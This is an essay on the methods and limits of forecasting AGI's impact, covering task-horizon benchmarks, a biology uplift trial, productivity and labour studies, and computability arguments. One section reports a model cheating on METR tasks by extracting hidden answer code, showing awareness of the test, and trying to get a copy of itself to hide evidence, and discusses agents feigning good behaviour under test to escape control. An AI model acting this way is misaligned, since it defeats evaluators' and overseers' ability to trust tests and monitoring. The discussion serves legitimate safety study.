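# Predicting the impact of artificial general intelligence in advance: methods, limits and standards of rigour

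## What it means to predict an AGI's impact, and why no experiment can settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Researchers do not agree that any existing system qualifies. Governments, investors and AI companies nevertheless make plans that depend on how AGI would affect jobs, economic output, the balance of power and public safety. A small field of study tries to estimate these effects in advance. Its researchers cannot experiment on an AGI, so they borrow methods from computer science, mathematics, philosophy and economics.

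An early attempt to establish the field took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, alongside the annual conference of researchers who were trying to build AGI. The philosopher Vincent Müller, one of the organisers, reprints their call in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), his editorial to the published papers. The call began, "How can we best predict the impact of future intelligent and superintelligent machines?" The organisers also asked how to combine ideas from computer science, mathematics and philosophy into an estimate of that impact, and how to ensure scientific rigour in a field without experiments.

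The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. Müller remarks that papers on risks displaced papers on impacts in general, and the word "impacts" disappeared from the volume's title. Of its nine papers, two deal with prediction, five discuss how to make a general AI safe or ethical, one sets out the danger, and one asks about the moral status of emulated brains. The organisers may have contributed to this imbalance. The event page, the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), offers $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety and no prize for an estimate of anything else. Safety work depends on prediction, since the designer of a safeguard must assume what the machine would do without it, but it doesn't cover effects on wages or growth.

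### Capability, deployment and transformation

An impact is a change that AI causes in society, whether in output, work, power or safety. A capability is something a system can do in a test, and it may stay in a laboratory for years without changing anything outside. Superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is also defined by its capabilities, so the definition doesn't specify what impact it would have.

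Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three targets that forecasters often run together. A capability exists from the moment that one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies put that capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation sets in when the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. (The policy research organisation RAND published this study. Language models wrote most of its text under the direction of human researchers, who found invented citations in the drafts and then checked every reference.)

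A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 can therefore both be right. The delay between AGI's arrival and its economic effects must also be forecast, and the evidence on its length is mixed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although signing up is much easier than reorganising a firm. A sufficiently capable system might also help its owners deploy it. But a system with dangerous abilities, in cybersecurity for example, can do harm before many people use it, which is why Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to capability and base labour policy on observed economic change.

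Writers also define the system being forecast in different ways. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) defines AGI as any AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, which a system might do without being able to do most jobs. Others define the system by its effects. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" originally meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A forecast that transformative AI will transform society is then true by definition, and the open question is whether any system will cause a change that large.

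### What counts as a prediction

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), one of the two Oxford papers on prediction, counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. Someone who believes such a statement expects a different future from someone who rejects it. The statement need not contain a date. The conservation of energy, for example, implies that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. Some impressive claims predict very little. Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This doesn't rule out AGI, because an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

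Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. The most familiar type gives a date or an outcome, such as a 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. In a scenario, the forecaster claims that an outcome follows if certain conditions hold. Robin Hanson, for example, argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if its owners could copy it easily and run it cheaply. In a plan, the forecaster claims that people who take certain steps will reach a certain goal. Steve Omohundro's "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", from the Oxford volume, is a plan about impact, since he expects developers to keep AI from harming people if they use formal methods to prove their systems safe. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers both problems that face some or all approaches to AI and claims about the field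 as a whole, such as the claim that AIs in general will show certain potentially dangerous behaviours.

Scenarios and plans are conditional forecasts, which are well suited to studying impact. For example, researchers can ask how cheap human-level AI would affect wages without knowing when it will arrive.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish six methods of prediction. A causal model derives the outcome from facts about the situation and a mechanism linking those facts to the outcome. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, for example, AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining what drives it. Fisher and Severini recount that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. A forecaster who takes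 the outside view places the new case in a class of similar past cases, perhaps earlier technological revolutions, and expects it to go as they did. Philosophical arguments start from concepts. Kornai argues, in a paper in the Oxford volume, that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand what is moral. Expert judgement fills the gaps that many arguments have. Non-expert judgement draws on less relevant knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues expect eminent physicists and chief executives to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else.

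Most forecasters mix these methods, sometimes without saying so. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity", put biological evolution, technology and computing into one class, which is the outside view. He then built a causal model that yields a date. One of its inputs was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which describes a trend without explaining its cause. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the prediction rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise, which readers will miss if they take the date for the result of a calculation.

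### Why nobody can run the experiment

Scientists ordinarily form a hypothesis, derive a prediction from it and test the prediction. They can hardly do this for AI predictions, which concern a machine that nobody has built or planned in detail, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such predictions deserve less confidence than those of even the "softest" sciences. Müller adds that nobody knows what form the machine will take. Most proposals for keeping a superintelligence safe assume an agent with goals, rather like a person, but it might have no goals or individuality. Calling it "intelligent" narrows the possibilities only a little, because intelligence is not a simple quantity on a single scale.

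Because no AGI exists to observe, predictions of its impact have to rest on assumptions. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to three questions that knowledge of present software cannot answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological change follows in the long run. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and warned of extinction, has attributed the division between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Some of the disagreement is about empirical matters, such as how fast firms adopt a tool, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

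Even the arrival of AGI would only partly test forecasts of its impact, because it may happen only once. Suppose a forecaster gives mass unemployment a 20% chance. Neither outcome would prove her wrong. Judging her calibration would take a long run of forecasts, to see whether events she gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, and no such run exists for AGI. A claim about AGI's impact is also a claim about what AGI causes. Testing it would mean comparing the world with AGI to the same world without it, as a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with those who did not, but there is no second world to serve as the control group. Comparing countries or firms that adopted AGI at different dates would give some evidence about wages and output, but not about an effect that reaches everybody at once, such as a general loss of human control.

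Wargames are a poor substitute for an experiment. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 wargames about the period after AGI, players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had, which is evidence about the players rather than about AGI's impact.

People learn to predict by finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. In the studies of expert performance that Armstrong and colleagues review, experts do much worse when this feedback is missing or late. If AGI's effects took as long as those of electrification, forecasters would wait decades for feedback. Nick Bostrom has also described a fast case, in which superintelligence follows human-level AI within minutes or days. Forecasters would then find out whether they were right only as the event happened, too late to help people prepare for it.

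Müller argues that AGI is also hard to forecast because it may be far more intelligent than the people who study it. He infers that humans might be unable to understand its ways even if they knew a great deal about it, though he concedes that this inference needs clarification. Unlike a fault line, an AGI could also follow the reasoning of the people studying it, so an experimenter would have to account for a subject that understood the experiment.

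Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but the Semiconductor Industry Association then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms planned their research to keep up with it. Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts of AGI to work similarly, by drawing money and talent into the field. Fisher and Severini describe a stronger form of this effect, in which anyone who believes that AGI will transform society has a reason to hurry to build it before a rival does. A forecast can also be self-defeating. If a government believes a prediction of mass unemployment and acts in time to prevent it, the prediction will turn out wrong even though it was useful.

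One remedy is to make forecasts conditional. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends writing forecasts in the form "if no action is taken, then" and presenting several scenarios instead of a single predicted future. This protects the forecaster's reputation, but once the government acts, the condition is false and nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

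### Other sciences with a single object

Some sciences cannot run the experiments that would settle their questions, but they can test models against the past. Cosmologists cannot make a second universe, but because light takes time to arrive, they see this one at many ages and can check a model against each. Climate scientists have only one Earth, but they can start a model from the conditions of an earlier decade and compare its output with the temperatures that followed. Macroeconomists cannot cause recessions at random, so they test their equations on decades of national accounts from many countries. In each of these sciences, a model that fails on the past loses support before anyone relies on it for the future. AGI has no past to test a model against. A forecaster can test parts of a model, for example on present AI systems or on the spread of earlier technologies, but then needs a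 further argument that AGI will resemble those cases.

Sarma and colleagues consider AGI forecasting most similar to early climate projection and pandemic preparedness modelling, where the stakes are high and the relevant events are too rare for modellers to correct their models regularly. The comparison is fair for a young field with few independent modelling teams. It is generous in another respect, because the first climate modellers could measure the atmosphere and epidemiologists could study earlier pandemics, while AGI forecasters have no AGI to observe.

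Müller doubted whether rigorous work was possible, because researchers knew very little about the thing whose risks they were discussing, and the AI of 2014 was not specific enough to limit the range of machines that might follow. He warned that their efforts could come to look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". He published the papers anyway because he thought cautious progress was better than none, and that high stakes justify research even into unlikely events, just as a 3% chance that a plane will crash is reason enough to get off.

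Forecasters in late 2026 have more evidence about AI to work with. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central to the work. Progress is weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that AI models designed evaluations for staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the staff found none of them useful. Such measurements narrow Müller's range of possible machines only if AGI develops from systems like these. They also measure capability rather than impact, so a forecaster who knew the October figure exactly would still have to work out how soon a hospital or a ministry would change how it operates.

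## What tests on existing AI systems can show

Researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, but predicting AGI's impact from the results takes three inferences. A forecaster has to assume that a later system will extend today's result in some predictable way, that people will get similar performance from it in ordinary use, and that this use will change society in a particular direction. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can write a small program today. The forecaster might infer that an agent will write large programs in 2029, that software firms will rely on it, and that programmers' wages will then fall. If she is 80% confident in each inference and they are independent, she should be only 51% confident in all three.

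### Measuring a system by the length of its tasks

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a script from four file names, and one of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

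probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If the logarithms are natural, the 80% horizon on the same curve is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

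The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. A 50% horizon means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length, but its chance of success on each one can be far from 50%. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

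Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. If the trend continued, AI systems would reach tasks of a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This is the first inference, from today's system to a later one, and it was inaccurate almost immediately. At that rate, horizons should have grown about 2.5-fold in the nine months after publication. One of the paper's main authors, in a note on the measure's limits for METR (2026), puts the actual growth at about sixfold and warns against extrapolating further. In one forecasting model built on these data, changing a single parameter, which sets how the difficulty of each further doubling changes, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

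### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

To place the midpoint of the curve, METR needs tasks hard enough that the system fails some. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. With so few long tasks, a single faulty task or a few lucky runs can shift the estimate a long way. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them.

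The human timings are a further source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, including most of the longer ones, and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task length might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any figure from 0 to 60%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 human minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

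In June 2026 a model's own behaviour made the measurement ambiguous. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
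|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals based instead on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Even if a time horizon were measured exactly, the second inference, from test performance to performance in use, would remain uncertain. METR's human professionals started each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. On some of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. An AI that completes a "two-hour" task of this kind might therefore replace only 7 to 24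 minutes of an experienced employee's work. AI agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. According to the METR note, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

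A system can also do well on a test yet give its user little help. Leading language models outperform experts on written questions about biological protocols, which has raised fears that they could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus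 from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

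That outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with language models achieved it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit, but its main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few people finishing, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

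Results on the separate tasks were somewhat more favourable. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. A modest benefit is thus more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for these users and these models. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger benefit, predicting success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

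The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not carry over. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such errors or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video is better than text for showing how to handle cells.

The result Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 doesn't carry over to the newer general-purpose models that had appeared by then. Some of the failures came from particular errors that a later model may not make, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific systems that make fewer of them. The main outcome could also change abruptly, because it required success at several tasks in a row. If the success rates on three tasks were 70%, 20% and 40%, and were independent, about 6% of people would complete all three. A model that raised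 only the middle rate to 80% would bring that to 22%. Users may also become more skilled at getting help from AI. None of this shows that later models give novices much more help, since better text may not remove the difficulty of manual work. The trial has to be run again to find out, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### More code, but not as much more software

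Software developers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work offers early evidence on the third inference, from use to outcome. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2.

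That multiple overstates the gain He and colleagues can attribute to AI, because it includes the effects of every other change at the company over those months. They therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same calendar month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Using two stricter methods, they estimated average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because the gain grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company is also an unusually favourable case, since it placed no limits on its engineers' use of AI.

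The extra code had to pass through review, in which a colleague checks each proposed change (a pull request) before it goes into the product. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues did not measure the value of the added code.

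*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all generations of tools together, commits (saved sets of changes to the code) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The study also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps grew but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that this means downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

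Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this elasticity shows the consequence. Let C be the amount of code and H the human work of checking and releasing it, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight for illustration:

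finished output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI made code unlimited while H stayed the same, the first term would vanish and finished output would rise by only 26%. A forecaster who used growth in code to measure growth in software would greatly overestimate it.

She would also be wrong to treat today's bottleneck as permanent. Part of H is review, and the company that He and colleagues studied has already moved much of its review to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among developers over whether people should review code at all, and quotes one company's instructions to its AI agents that humans must not review it. How much a more capable system raises output will depend partly on such decisions, which no test of the system would reveal. The marketplace figures are also ambiguous, because Demirer and colleagues cannot tell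 whether the additional apps are poor or users need more time to find them.

### Young workers and the difficulty of finding a cause

Effects on employment are even harder to test in a laboratory. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review the early evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that, since generative AI came into wide use, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers were little affected. This is the pattern one would expect if firms were using AI for tasks they used to give beginners.

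Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted generative AI. This suggests that something else may have reduced hiring. Other results that Karger and colleagues cite also count against a large effect so far. Davis found that wages in highly exposed sectors had not fallen, and Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

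The American comparison is weak evidence of cause because "exposed" occupations differ from others in more than their exposure to AI. Software firms, for example, are also sensitive to interest rates and investors' enthusiasm, and a downturn in technology hiring would affect beginners in exposed jobs first. The Danish comparison partly avoids this problem by comparing firms, but it could miss an effect that spreads beyond the firms that adopt AI. A firm without AI may stop hiring because a competitor with AI has taken its customers, or because its managers expect to need fewer juniors soon. Adoption would then seem to make no difference, even though AI had caused the decline in both firms. Nobody assigned AI to employers at random, so neither study can establish cause as firmly as a trial could.

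### When the system can recognise the test

A test could also mislead because of the system's own intentions. In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell raised this objection of principle in the journal *Science*, about agents that plan over long periods and are capable enough to understand their own situation. If such an agent would gain by escaping human control, its best plan may be to behave well while its developers can still switch it off. Good behaviour in a test would then reveal little about what it would do later.

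Testers could give the agent a real opportunity to escape. This would be informative, but if the agent took the opportunity, the test would cause the disaster. They could instead stage a false opportunity in a sealed environment. This is safe, but they may learn nothing from it, because a sufficiently capable agent could recognise the pretence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

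Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, that a dangerous system would misbehave in 60% of tests, and that a safe one never would. After one test without misbehaviour, the chance of danger falls to about 9%. If a dangerous system always recognises the test and behaves well, dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to pass, so the chance stays at 20% however many tests they run.

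The argument requires an agent that has long-term aims in conflict with its developers' aims and can tell a test from reality. Evidence for the second condition is growing. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This behaviour falls well short of the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, and METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was open enough to detect. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

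Testing can still produce evidence if developers start early enough. A smaller system may show a dangerous tendency before it can hide one, and its mistakes are likely to do less harm. Developers can then release each stronger system in stages, first to a few users with limited permissions, and watch how it behaves on real work. Real work contains no staged scenario for the system to recognise, although it may still detect that it is being monitored. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models in internal use with uncovering incidents. It also supports OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

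Staged release works only if the tendency appears before the ability to conceal it, and if capabilities grow slowly enough for each stage to give warning about the next. Outsiders would also need to check the results. METR considers it impossible for ordinary pre-release tests to rule out that a model has simply become better at evading the monitors, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its work on GPT-5.6 Sol was not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the published account and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

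## Whether a more capable mind can be predicted at all

Some writers claim that no method could predict what a mind more capable than ours will do. This goes much further than saying that an agent can defeat a particular test by recognising it and behaving well. If these writers are right, the other ways of estimating AGI's impact are hardly worth trying. One argument for their claim comes from the theory of computation and another from the nature of superior intelligence. The philosopher Karl Popper made a third, based on the growth of knowledge, which he applied to human history.

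### The halting problem and a general test for harm

The halting problem is to find a general procedure that takes any computer program with its input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever", so either answer would be wrong.

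Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. They imagine a procedure called Harm, which decides for every program and input whether running the program would ever harm people. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer.
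2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T finishes.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out some fixed harmful act.
4. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T finishes. It does harm if T finishes and no harm if T runs for ever.
5. Apply Harm to the new program. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
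6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm does not exist.

The same argument applies to properties of behaviour other than harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that superintelligence is a property of behaviour, so no general procedure could even identify which programs are superintelligent.

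To extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that the superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Containing it with certainty would then require a procedure that works for every program.

### Particular programs on finite machines

The proof doesn't rule out predicting one particular system or a few, which is usually all a forecaster needs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point the following month in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. A person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people are not unpredictable in principle, because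 they have reasons for what they do. CSER argues that engineers could likewise build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that Turing's result leaves some programs predictable, and that approximate methods could, at best, make the error rate of a test for harm as small as one likes, though never zero. The remaining error matters to an engineer who wants a guarantee, but much less to a forecaster, who deals in probabilities.

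One example in an earlier version of the paper has since shown how much people can find out about particular programs. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) discuss "busy beavers", the programs that write the most symbols before stopping among simple machines of a given size. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 mathematicians believed that about 40 machines with five internal states never stop, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed that the record-holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, could not be beaten. Its members used several methods, each suited to some of the machines. The behaviour of some six-state machines depends on unsolved mathematical problems.

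Real computers also have finite memory and run for a finite time. One can always find out whether a program does something within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps, but this takes about as long as the program itself and requires the program's input. For an AI at work in society, the input includes what people, firms and governments will do, and nobody can copy that into a simulation. This difficulty is unrelated to the halting problem, and it is the more serious of the two for estimates of impact.

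Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, observe that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, a tester could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. This is impractical, because even 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, allow roughly 10^301 different inputs. Melo and colleagues prefer to build a guarantee into the system. A second program judges each output and replaces any that it rejects with one it is known to approve, so the combined system never produces a rejected output, whatever the network does. The hard part is writing the second program, because to judge impact it would have to predict what people will do with each output, which is the original forecasting problem.

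Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such checks cover only one fixed system. He defines an AGI as a system that can run any program and rewrite itself without limit, though a system could do most economically valuable work without meeting this definition. His preprint gives a proof that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe.

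That conclusion goes further than the proof. In Melo and colleagues' design, as long as the judge stays fixed and the network behind it still finishes running, the network can change in any way and every output will still meet the judge's standard. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as sacrifices, and he may be right that they reduce a system's generality. But the dispute is then about how useful a system with a guarantee can be, not about whether anyone can predict it.

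We can often learn little about actual cases from results about all possible cases. For example, under the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, no search method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose each of three closed boxes is either empty or holds a coin. Over all eight arrangements, the contents of the first box are no guide to the contents of the others, so no order of opening the boxes finds a coin sooner on average. Real problems have regularities that a good method can exploit, so the theorem leaves room for general intelligence. Edmonds's argument against a universal intelligence rules out little because he based it on this theorem.

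### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

The argument from superior intelligence is that people cannot predict what a much more intelligent mind would do, and it does not rely on a theory of computation. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that science-fiction authors had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge, himself a novelist, meant that an author cannot work out what a character far cleverer than the author would do.

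In chess, the likely winner can be foreseeable even when the moves are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so if he had to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect that Kasparov will win.

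In *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will come up heads. However, the overall result is predictable for a different reason in each case. Coin tosses are independent, so their deviations tend to cancel out. Kasparov chooses all his moves to win the game, in response to what his opponent does. Replacing one of his moves with a random legal one might make him lose, whereas replacing one coin toss with another would barely change the proportion of heads.

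Chess players can put numbers on such predictions. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, counting a draw as half a point,

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 0.91. The formula uses only the difference in ratings and does not predict any moves. As that difference grows, the weaker player can predict the result with more confidence, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess.

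*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Suppose a person could. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it unaided. But someone could predict the system's decisions by running an exact copy of it on the same input, without being any cleverer themselves. A novice can also predict a grandmaster's reply when only one move is legal. The proof therefore establishes at most that an unaided person could not predict every decision exactly. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability is similarly narrow. It concerns predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he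 accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. It lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997. Predicting a win therefore required knowing which player was stronger, as well as knowing Deep Blue's goal.

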